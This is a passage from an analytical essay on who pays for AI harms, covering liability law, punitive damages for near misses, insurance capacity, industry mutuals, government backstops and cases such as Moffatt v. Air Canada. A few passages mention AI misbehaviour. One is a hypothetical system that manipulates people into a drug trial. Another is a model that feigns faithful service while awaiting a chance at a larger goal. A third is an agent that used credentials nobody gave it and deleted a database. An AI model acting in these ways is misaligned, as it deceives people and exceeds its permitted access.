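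Suppose also that a precaution costing $300 million a year would halve the risk. It would save society $500 million a year, but under strict liability it would save the company only $50 million. Under a perfect negligence rule, taking the precaution would free the company from all liability, saving it $100 million a year, which is still less than the precaution costs. The company also has no financial reason to care whether the disaster costs $100 billion or $200 billion, since either would bankrupt it.

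In 1990 the economist T. Randolph Beard added a qualification, which Trout summarizes. If a disaster bankrupts the company, its victims will take whatever money it has left, including any it saved by skimping on precautions. In effect, the company pays for a precaution only if no disaster happens. If the chance of disaster were still 50% after the company had taken the $300 million precaution, the precaution would in effect cost it $150 million. If the remaining chance were 0.5%, it would cost $298.5 million, so Beard's point matters little for rare catastrophes. It also applies only to precautions that make a disaster less likely, not to those that make it smaller.

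Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, as strong evidence that companies take less care when bankruptcy limits what they can lose. The study also found that requiring drillers to carry insurance helped. But drilling is an old industry with familiar hazards, so an insurer can judge the risk of a well far more easily than that of a new AI model.

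The law has to require the insurance because a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring against damages it will never pay. If an insurer covered the whole $100 billion at a fair price, the premium would be $1 billion a year. Halving the risk would cut the premium by $500 million, so the company would buy the $300 million precaution. This assumes that the insurer can recognize the precaution and that insurers will sell $100 billion of cover.

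### Whether frontier developers could pay

In 2025, Trout asked whether the leading AI developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion bill, roughly the most that insurers cover for any one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but OpenAI and Anthropic might have gone bankrupt without more money from investors.

A $20 billion bill would probably no longer bankrupt Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has about $131 billion on hand, though it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power.

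AI could contribute to a disaster that costs far more than its developer could pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use AI to release a more destructive virus. Anthropic's cash would cover less than 1% of that sum.

Trout once treated judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay all the damages it owes, as the industry's main problem, but was surprised to conclude in 2025 that other distortions matter at least as much. The simple model of judgment-proofness counts only a company's current assets, but the owners of a fast-growing company could also lose its future profits. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for a major accident.

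Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specializes in AI, gives judgment-proofness more weight. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate the victims. If he is right, even a company with $131 billion is judgment-proof for the disasters that account for most of the expected harm. Past AI accidents cannot settle the question, because none has come close to that size.

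### Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity

Weil's proposal starts from a weakness of negligence law. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Weil describes a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or should have made the trip.

Weil expects courts to judge AI developers the same way, by asking whether a company ran the standard tests rather than whether it should have released the model. But nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer could follow every standard practice and still release a dangerous model, and sometimes the only adequate precaution may be to delay the release.

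Weil therefore wants courts to treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. This legal doctrine covers uncommon activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, that create a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Anyone who carries out such an activity is strictly liable for harm that results from its special danger. Because the doctrine focuses on physical harm, it would probably do little for a business whose agent deleted its bookings.

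### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability doesn't help if the company can't pay. Anthropic told California lawmakers in 2024 that it supported holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Weil replied that nobody can sue after human extinction, and that the damages from a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

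Weil proposes making companies pay for such risks earlier, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Courts would award them when an AI system caused a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted it to deceive anyone. Under Weil's proposal, the victims could collect compensation for their injuries, plus damages for the risk that such a system might do something far worse.

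The size of the award depends on how often these near misses, or warning shots, happen. Suppose the $10 billion company has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is again $1 billion a year. After the disaster, the company could pay $10 billion, leaving $990 billion that nobody could collect. If it causes one warning shot a year on average, there will be about 1,000 for every disaster, and the court can divide the uncollectable harm among them:

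$990 billion ÷ 1,000 = $990 million per warning shot

If there were only one warning shot a century, there would be about ten for every disaster, and each award would have to be $99 billion, of which the company could pay at most $10 billion. The table leaves out ordinary compensation for the warning shots.

| | No punitive damages | One warning shot a year | One warning shot a century |
|---|---|---|---|
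| Award needed per warning shot | – | $990 million | $99 billion |
| Award the company can pay | – | $990 million | $10 billion |
| Company's expected cost per year | $10 million | $1 billion | $110 million |
| Share of expected harm it bears | 1% | 100% | 11% |

Weil acknowledges this limit. If there are 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, such damages are unlikely to deter companies from the most extreme risks.

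Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, as predicted before training and measured before release. A company that couldn't get an affordable policy from an insurer would have to stop. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that the insurer would be a useful check on leaders who underestimate the danger or don't expect warning shots.

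### Where punitive damages could fail

The most dangerous AI systems may be the least likely to give warning shots, meaning smaller harms that lead to lawsuits before a catastrophe. Weil notes that a system might pretend to serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to achieve a more ambitious goal, leaving no earlier harm to sue over. If warning shots prove unlikely, Weil suggests that governments may need to approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

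Companies might also learn to prevent warning shots without preventing catastrophes. A developer could block the specific tricks that led to lawsuits and leave its model just as prone to deceive people in other ways. Weil addresses this problem in a discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* by tying punitive damages to the most cost-effective precaution against the smaller harm. The company would pay them only to the extent that this precaution would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

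The PocketOS deletion shows how hard this test could be to apply. If the cheapest precaution was a 48-hour delay at Railway, Anthropic would owe little or nothing in punitive damages, because the delay would not have protected against a more dangerous model. If the cheapest precaution was training the model not to use credentials that nobody had given it, the award might be large, because the same training might prevent much worse behaviour. The people involved could not agree on whose precautions mattered most.

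A court would also have to estimate the likelihood and cost of a disaster that never happened. In the example, if the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the correct award would fall from $990 million to $99 million. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by more than a factor of ten. Weil wants safety researchers to prioritize developing better ways to estimate these risks.

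American courts are unlikely to adopt the scheme on their own. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles. Punitive damages currently require malicious or reckless conduct, and no court has based them on injuries that might have happened but did not. Judges could change both rules, but Weil sees no way for them to do so only for AI and therefore thinks legislation is more likely. With legislation, companies would also know in advance what they might owe, whereas courts can only decide cases as they arise. If AI advances very quickly, the first judgments could come too late.

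Even the strict liability part has critics. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that it could make the people it is supposed to protect safer but still leave them worse off. This would happen if the gain in safety were worth less than the increase in what they pay to insure against injury.

### What liability cannot pay for

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability should be the main way to govern AI. Weil rejects the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. But in *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that liability alone doesn't solve underinvestment in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

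Alignment research is a public good because rivals can copy the results without sharing the cost. Suppose a new training method would cost $500 million to develop and would prevent $200 million of harm at each of five companies, or $1 billion in total. A company that pays for all the harm it causes would save only $200 million by developing the method, so it has reason to wait for a rival to do the work. Higher damages would make the research more valuable to each company but would not remove this incentive to wait. Weil suggests supporting such research through prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy.

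Liability also works poorly when many steps separate the cause from the harm. Weil doubts that anyone could sue over AI-generated misinformation in an election. A developer might also publish details that help slower rivals catch up, which could lead the top companies to rush their own products. Someone injured as a result couldn't realistically sue the developer that published the details. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, and governments that use AI are often immune from lawsuits.

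### Why private insurance runs out

AI catastrophes also expose insurers to accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about ten claims a year and almost never more than 25. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it causes the loss at every one of them. The insurer will typically pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but with the shared flaw the insurer needs $1 billion available instead of about $25 million.

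A failure in one AI model could cause losses at many businesses at once, because three model providers account for more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Agents from different providers could also cause losses together by reacting to one another, for example in a market. Insurers can exclude failures of the underlying model from coverage, but their customers would then bear those losses.

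Trout and colleagues expect that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, but that insurers could still pay them. They consider a disaster above about $50 billion "all but uninsurable" by conventional private markets. The $50 billion figure is a rule of thumb from the glossary of their 2026 report and is not based on a model of the insurance market.

It is plausible given the size of the industry. American property and casualty insurers hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, but that money also backs their other policies, which Trout roughly estimates promise $30 trillion to $45 trillion in total. An insurer that staked a large part of its surplus on AI might be unable to pay hurricane claims in the same year.

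### What frontier developers can buy now

AI developers can buy far less than $50 billion of cover. They hold ordinary technology company policies, which cover professional mistakes, injuries, property damage and some cyber incidents. Trout is almost certain that these policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. The policies also cap the insurer's payment on each claim.

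Trout concluded from conversations with insurers that a few specialists might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover if the law required developers to buy it. The yearly premium would be about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum payout. Trout expects developers would struggle to find a seller for cover much above $500 million.

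Anthropic told investors about the same problem in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026 for a planned public share sale. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports the company's warning that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that such losses might also be beyond insurers' expertise.

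Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights this filing's mention of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while Mowshowitz finds that it discusses existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

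The filing is more informative about actual costs. According to Sellers, Anthropic has given some indemnities with no cap, faces rising costs for directors and officers insurance, and had a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance didn't fully cover. That settlement was only 3% of the $50 billion threshold and had nothing to do with an agent's mistakes.

OpenAI has looked for alternatives to conventional insurance. The news report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* states that the company, which had raised nearly $60 billion at the time, had considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims. It had also discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures.

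A captive insurer can make sure that money is available for victims, but it is less likely to make its owner more careful. If OpenAI's executives were overconfident about a new model, a subsidiary that answers to them would find it hard to refuse cover or demand a delay.

### A mutual and a narrow mandate

For this reason, Trout would not let developers use captive insurers to meet any insurance requirement. The proposed mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial strength rating. The policy could not exclude the disasters that insurers usually leave out, such as biological attacks, infrastructure failures or widespread failures of AI agents.

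Since nobody currently sells such a policy, the mandate on its own could halt frontier development. Trout wants developers to respond by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they failed to agree, the government could force existing insurers to provide the cover through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects that arrangement to cost developers more than a mutual would, which gives them a reason to form the mutual first.

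A mutual could overcome several problems that ordinary insurers face. Its members would know more than an outside insurer about how to test one another's models, and could lend it engineers. They would also have a reason to object to one another's recklessness, because they would share the losses. The mutual could help with the public goods problem that liability leaves unsolved. It could fund the $500 million training method from the earlier example, since it would benefit from fewer losses at all five companies. Trout points out that mutuals account for nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective regulators, including one in nuclear power.

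The small number of members is a serious weakness. Trout and colleagues think a mutual could stay independent enough of any single member to act as a check, but that is less reassuring if all the members want the same thing. Five companies racing to release more capable models might agree on lenient tests, and each might hesitate to report a rival that could later report it. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's filing describes additional safety testing as a possible threat to its competitive position. A common rule would ease that competitive pressure among members, but they would still worry about companies outside the group.

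The mandate would work better alongside strict liability. Under negligence, Trout warns, an insurer covering the whole industry might even oppose higher safety standards.

A mutual with five members also spreads risk poorly. If one member caused $50 billion of harm and all five shared the bill equally, each would owe $10 billion. Trout and colleagues accept that the mutual would need conventional insurers as partners, though they don't expect those insurers to provide most of the money.

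The proposal in Oxford Law Blogs would create a similar shared interest without an insurer. Each developer would be liable for its own disaster until its money ran out, and the other frontier developers would then pay the rest. With five companies worth $10 billion each, victims of a $100 billion disaster could collect up to $50 billion instead of $10 billion. But a $1 trillion disaster would still leave 95% of the harm uncompensated. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil estimates that joint liability in general increases the largest collectable loss by less than a factor of ten.

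### Catastrophe bonds and government backstops

Investors outside the insurance industry could supply some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a trust in return for high interest. If a specified AI disaster happens before the bond expires, the trust uses the money to pay claims, and otherwise the investors get it back. The money is set aside from the start, so victims don't have to worry that the insurer will go bankrupt.

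Some advocates also hope the price of these bonds would show what investors think about the danger. Trout and colleagues are doubtful, because AI companies know much more about their models than investors do. Somebody would still have to test the models and estimate the risk before a bond could be sold. Catastrophe bonds are also expensive, and supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

Only the state is left to cover the largest losses. Trout and colleagues suggest that private insurance should pay first, then the industry mutual and bonds, and finally the government, similar to American nuclear insurance. In return, the government could demand payment, security measures and more transparency. It could also share summary results from classified tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. Private insurers couldn't produce these results themselves.

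A backstop becomes a subsidy if the government charges too little for it. Suppose it covers the second $50 billion of the $100 billion disaster, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. The fair fee would be $500 million a year. If the government charged a flat $100 million, taxpayers would in effect give the company $400 million a year, and making its models safer wouldn't lower the company's fee. A fair fee would fall by $250 million if the company halved the chance of the disaster.

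*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging AI developers a fee for the risk of catastrophic harm, as part of a compulsory government scheme. Officials would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. To encourage honest answers, they would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Because developers would pay every year, the fee could influence them even if a disaster would leave nobody able to sue. In principle it could cover the risk of human extinction, for which no compensation is possible, and so would work more like a tax than insurance.

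Whether taxpayers should support the industry in this way is partly a political question. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) asks what justifies using public money to underwrite private technology that, unlike vaccination, doesn't clearly provide a public good. Tran also points out that AI can harm people in other countries, who may have no access to a national scheme in the developer's home country.

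Trout and colleagues reply that taxpayers already carry much of this risk, because no government can credibly promise to withhold help after a disaster. If so, charging developers in advance is better than rescuing victims or companies later for nothing in return. But the fee would make developers more careful only if it varied with the level of danger, and many of the people best able to judge that danger work for the companies that would pay the fee.

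## Whether the law makes those who build agents pay

Most of the special rules proposed for catastrophes would need new legislation. Under the law as of December 2026, a business that uses an AI agent to serve its customers will probably have to pay for the agent's mistakes, but it is much less clear that the companies that built the agent will. Apart from copyright disputes, the best-known suits against those companies concern deaths, discrimination and damaged reputations, and few concern botched tasks.

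Nobody can sue an AI agent itself. The actuary Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons, so the law attributes their actions to their owners. Air Canada challenged that principle in a dispute over a refund of less than C$900.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and then applied for the lower fare, which Air Canada refused.

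Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website. He ordered it to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

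The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. Yet Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers did not name any test or filter that the airline should have used. It was enough that the chatbot's answer was wrong and that the airline couldn't explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. In practice, this comes close to strict liability for the deployer.

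Air Canada bore the whole loss, and no supplier of the chatbot was a party to the case. The decision is a weak precedent because a small claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never filed them, so a better-prepared company might do better.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, calling it their "agent" (Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*, 2026). In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf, so the term here refers to Workday, not its software.

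A federal court in California let the case against Workday proceed in July 2024. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. HR Dive reports that in 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants to pursue the age discrimination claim together.

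A later ruling under California law may matter more to other vendors. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that the court rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable as an agent only if its employer customers were liable too. A vendor could therefore be liable for discrimination even if none of its customers were.

No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. Workday argues that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people, and in July 2026 it was still seeking an early appeal on that point, according to Mealey's *Workday* (2026). So far the case has brought the vendor legal fees and bad publicity. Mobley's theory depends on anti-discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents in the legal sense, so it would not help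 a company whose AI coding agent had deleted a database.

### Suits against Google and OpenAI

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation in 2025. An AI summary in Google's search results had wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River said it lost customers because of the summary and sought at least $110 million. The suit was still pending at the end of 2025. Google trained the model, built the product and released it to the public, so it had no separate vendor or deployer to blame.

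The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for negligence and strict product liability. TechRound reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT encouraged him. Other families have since brought similar suits. In 2025, state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot companies to warn them about harm to children.

The families' suits test whether a chatbot counts as a product. Courts have historically applied strict product liability to tangible goods, as the law firm Anderson Kill notes. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead in a case over another teenager's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court could review the ruling.

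| Case | Harm claimed | Party sued | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Overpaid fares | Deployer | C$812.02 paid by the deployer |
| Mobley v. Workday | Discrimination | Vendor | No finding of liability; early appeal sought in July 2026 |
| Wolf River v. Google | Damaged reputation, lost sales | Provider, vendor and deployer in one | Pending at the end of 2025 |
| Families' suits against OpenAI | Deaths and other harm to users | Provider and vendor in one | Pending |

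### Why financial loss is hard to recover

Each of these claimants had an established legal claim that fitted the harm. A business that loses money because someone else's agent made a mistake often has none. In the United States and Canada, a company whose carelessness causes an outsider only financial loss usually doesn't have to pay unless a contract or a specific legal duty requires it. American lawyers call this the economic loss rule. If a truck hits a shop, the owner can claim for the wall and for sales lost during the repairs, but if it hits the only bridge to the shop, the owner usually can't claim for lost sales.

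Courts have two main reasons for the rule. One careless act can cost a huge number of people money, so liability could be almost unlimited, and businesses can often protect themselves through contracts or insurance. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak drove away thousands of residents. The following year, in *1688782 Ontario Inc. v. Maple Leaf Foods*, Canada's Supreme Court rejected a claim by sandwich shop franchisees for profits lost when their meat supplier, with which they had no direct contract, recalled contaminated products.

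The rental businesses that used PocketOS were in a similar position. They could rely on their contracts with PocketOS, but would struggle to recover a morning's lost trade from Anthropic or Cursor. They might argue that losing their booking records was property damage. American courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as property damage, so whether the argument works might depend on the state.

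Moffatt's loss was purely financial, but the law of negligent misrepresentation makes an exception for people who reasonably rely on a company's careless statements. An agent that misquotes a price may therefore be easier to sue over than one that deletes a file. In Europe, French law has no general bar on claims for pure financial loss, while German negligence law is much more restrictive.

The rule weakens a provider's incentive to invest. In the earlier example, a model provider with twenty similar customers needed to bear only 3% of the harm for a fix to be worthwhile. When the harm is an outsider's financial loss, the provider may legally bear none of it unless a series of contracts passes the loss back. Vendors and providers often disclaim or cap what they owe under those contracts.

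### What European law covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, and the company then has to disprove it.

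The directive also lets an injured person claim against a model's maker, as well as the agent product's vendor, if a defect in the model makes the product defective. Neither can avoid that liability through a contract with the injured person. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

But the directive covers few of the losses that agents typically cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. Financial loss alone doesn't qualify. A European company in PocketOS's position couldn't claim under the directive for its deleted database, nor could a professor whose lecture notes an agent had erased.

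A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, could have helped some of these claimants. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and to prove that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims for carelessness still fall under each member state's own law.

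### California and federal pre-emption

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they aren't liable because the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was at fault. The law rules out Air Canada's boldest argument but creates no new right to compensation.

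SB 53, the California transparency law that sceptics of insurance welcomed, does even less for victims. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it caps financial penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The penalties go to the state, so injured people would have to sue under ordinary liability law.

Congress could override (pre-empt) state laws like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. A federal statute would affect injured people most if it also displaced ordinary state negligence and product liability law, which covers far more cases than the AI statutes do.

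### How seldom deployers appear in the data

Individual cases can't show how often liability reaches each kind of company, but *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND, offers some figures. They examined insurers' filings, state laws and two public databases, one of incidents involving generative AI and one of lawsuits about it. Hinton (2026) reports the main counts in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

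Of 713 incidents, 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 (60%) accused developers of violating intellectual property rights or training their models improperly. Any errors by agents must be among the other 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits. Sellers writes that deployers "barely register in the data yet" (*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, 2026).

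These figures do show that developers get sued, but mostly over how they obtained their training data. Although a copyright judgment may make a company buy licences, it gives the company no reason to prevent agent errors such as deleting files.

The incident figures depend heavily on how researchers sort the cases. *Visible to the Court* (2026), which compares American federal court opinions with a broader set of AI incidents, puts only 8.5% of incidents under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, and 26% under safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems. The second category has no clear counterpart among the court opinions. Its absence is consistent with many malfunctions giving their victims no good legal claim, though victims may also have settled privately or lost too little to sue.

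Researchers can also find it hard to tell who the deployer was. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) had two coders identify the companies behind 1,901 incidents and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but only 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers.

Insurers' records also undercount AI losses. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet it isn't among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz, a large insurer, says many AI losses are recorded under labels such as cyber or product liability. Deployers may therefore be paying for more agent errors than the public databases show.

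The consulting firm J.S. Held sees litigation moving away from how AI systems are built and toward how they act after deployment (Carolino, 2026, *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment*). If so, counts of past lawsuits will understate the pressure on vendors and deployers.

### Negligence or strict liability for ordinary harm

Under negligence law, the deployer tends to pay because its mistakes are the easiest to prove. A claimant can point to a missing backup or an approval step that nobody switched on. To blame the model provider, the claimant would have to show that a different training method was available, affordable and likely to have prevented the error. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports that deployers are legally responsible for a model's outputs even though they can't see how it was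 trained. It adds that strict liability doesn't generally apply to them, though they can be liable for carelessness, misleading statements or breaches of regulations.

Strict liability for vendors and providers would remove the need to prove carelessness. But American product liability is not fully strict. As the newsletter Hyperdimensional explains, guidance published for judges in 1998 moved claims about a product's design towards weighing its risks against its usefulness, which resembles negligence. Every copy of a model is the same, so most complaints about its behaviour would concern its design. The claimant could therefore still have to prove that a better model was possible.

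Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, opposes a broad move to strict liability for companies that distribute AI. Supporters of strict liability argue that AI is too opaque for victims to prove negligence, so companies should pay for all the injuries they cause and insure themselves against the cost. Geistfeld replies that many victims already have health or other insurance, so strict liability would add a second layer of insurance for the same injuries, which customers would pay for through higher prices.

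Suppose strict liability prevented $3 of injuries per customer each year. Suppose it also added $5 per customer in legal and administrative costs, to compensate people whose health insurance would have paid anyway. Customers would be safer but $2 a year worse off.

This objection is strongest for bodily injury in places where most people have health insurance. It's weaker when a business loses money because of an agent, since the business's own cyber policy may not cover the loss. But strict product liability seldom covers purely financial loss either, so it would do little to help that business unless lawmakers extended it. For everyday agent errors, the economic loss rule probably matters more than the choice between negligence and strict liability.

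When several companies are at fault, another rule decides how much the victim can collect from each. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) contrasts proportionate liability with joint and several liability. Suppose a court finds a deployer 90% responsible for a $100,000 loss and the vendor 10%, and the deployer has no money. Under proportionate liability, the vendor pays $10,000 and the victim bears the rest. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from the vendor. That gives a wealthy vendor or provider a strong reason to care about customers who couldn't pay, but it could also make the vendor pay mainly for its customer's carelessness. American states differ on which rule they apply.

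### Shielding certified companies

Some proposals would protect companies from lawsuits if they met a safety standard. Hyperdimensional suggests that AI developers could accept a central regulator in return for limits on their liability. Alternatively, a standards body could set best practices, and companies that followed them would be protected from lawsuits. A start-up that preferred its own methods could ignore the standard and rely on liability insurance. California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have given developers of certified AI models a defence against claims for injury and property damage.

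Such a shield would make certification valuable. Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose agent causes $2 million of harm a year, is strictly liable for all of it. If certification required the $600,000 fix and removed all liability, it would save the company $1.4 million a year. But the company would then have no legal reason to reduce harm further. If another fix cost $200,000 and prevented $500,000 of the remaining harm, the company would buy it only if it were still liable.

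The result therefore depends on the standard and how quickly it changes. An out-of-date standard would protect companies that ignored better methods, and a certifier paid by those companies might hesitate to tighten it. A milder version would let courts presume that a certified company had taken reasonable care, but allow victims to prove otherwise. That would keep some pressure on the company after certification.

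Hyperdimensional also proposes replacing many lawsuits with contracts that AI systems would negotiate for each use of an agent. An AI company might offer generous cover to a florist and much less to a hospital, and in return the contract would shield the company from other claims. A reader objected that this misses the hardest case, where the injured person never signed a contract. Under the proposal, the contracts would include compensation for such people, but they would have no say in the amount.

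### The rulings that would settle it

The most informative ruling would come from an appeal court, in a case brought by a business that had lost money through another company's agent and had no contract with the agent's vendor or model provider. If the business won, providers would have to count such losses when deciding what to spend on reliability; otherwise, they could largely ignore these losses unless customers negotiated better contracts. A decision that business data counts as property would also help companies whose data an agent had destroyed, but not those whose agent had ordered the wrong supplies.

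Courts hearing the OpenAI suits could decide whether a chatbot is a product and what a claimant must prove about its design, which would matter most for claims of bodily harm. The court in Mobley could confirm that a vendor is directly liable when it takes over a customer's decisions. Other courts would then have to decide whether that reasoning applies outside discrimination law. In Europe, the first important judgments under the new directive will probably concern when a general-purpose model counts as a defective component of someone else's agent.

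Any of these cases could settle before a higher court decides it, as the Character.AI case did. The claimants would be paid, but other companies would learn little about what they might owe.

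## Whether customers and their contracts make vendors pay

Vendors face pressure from customers as well as courts. Customers can cancel their subscriptions, insist on a lower price or demand a contract that makes the vendor pay for its agent's mistakes. This pressure may matter more than the threat of a lawsuit, because a business that loses only money often has no claim against a company it never dealt with.

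### The uneasy case for product liability

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that manufacturers often have good reason to make safe products even if injured customers can't sue. Customers who think a product is dangerous will avoid it or pay less for it, and regulators often set safety standards. Liability therefore deserves credit only for the safety it adds beyond what customers and regulators already bring about. Researchers had studied several widely sold products and found no measurable improvement in safety from liability.

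Liability also brings high legal expenses. On average, victims and companies together spend more than a dollar on them for every dollar that victims receive. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability often isn't worth its cost for widely sold products such as cars and medicines, whose faults quickly attract attention. They find a better case for liability when few people buy the product, or when a company harms strangers who can't punish it by shopping elsewhere, such as fishermen affected by an oil spill. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) challenged their scepticism in the same law review.

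The argument fits AI agents only in part. The leading coding agents are widely sold, and their failures make the news. But few agents face safety regulation as detailed as that for cars and medicines. A business may also build an agent for its own use, in which case no other buyers can learn from the agent's errors.

### Customers and outsiders

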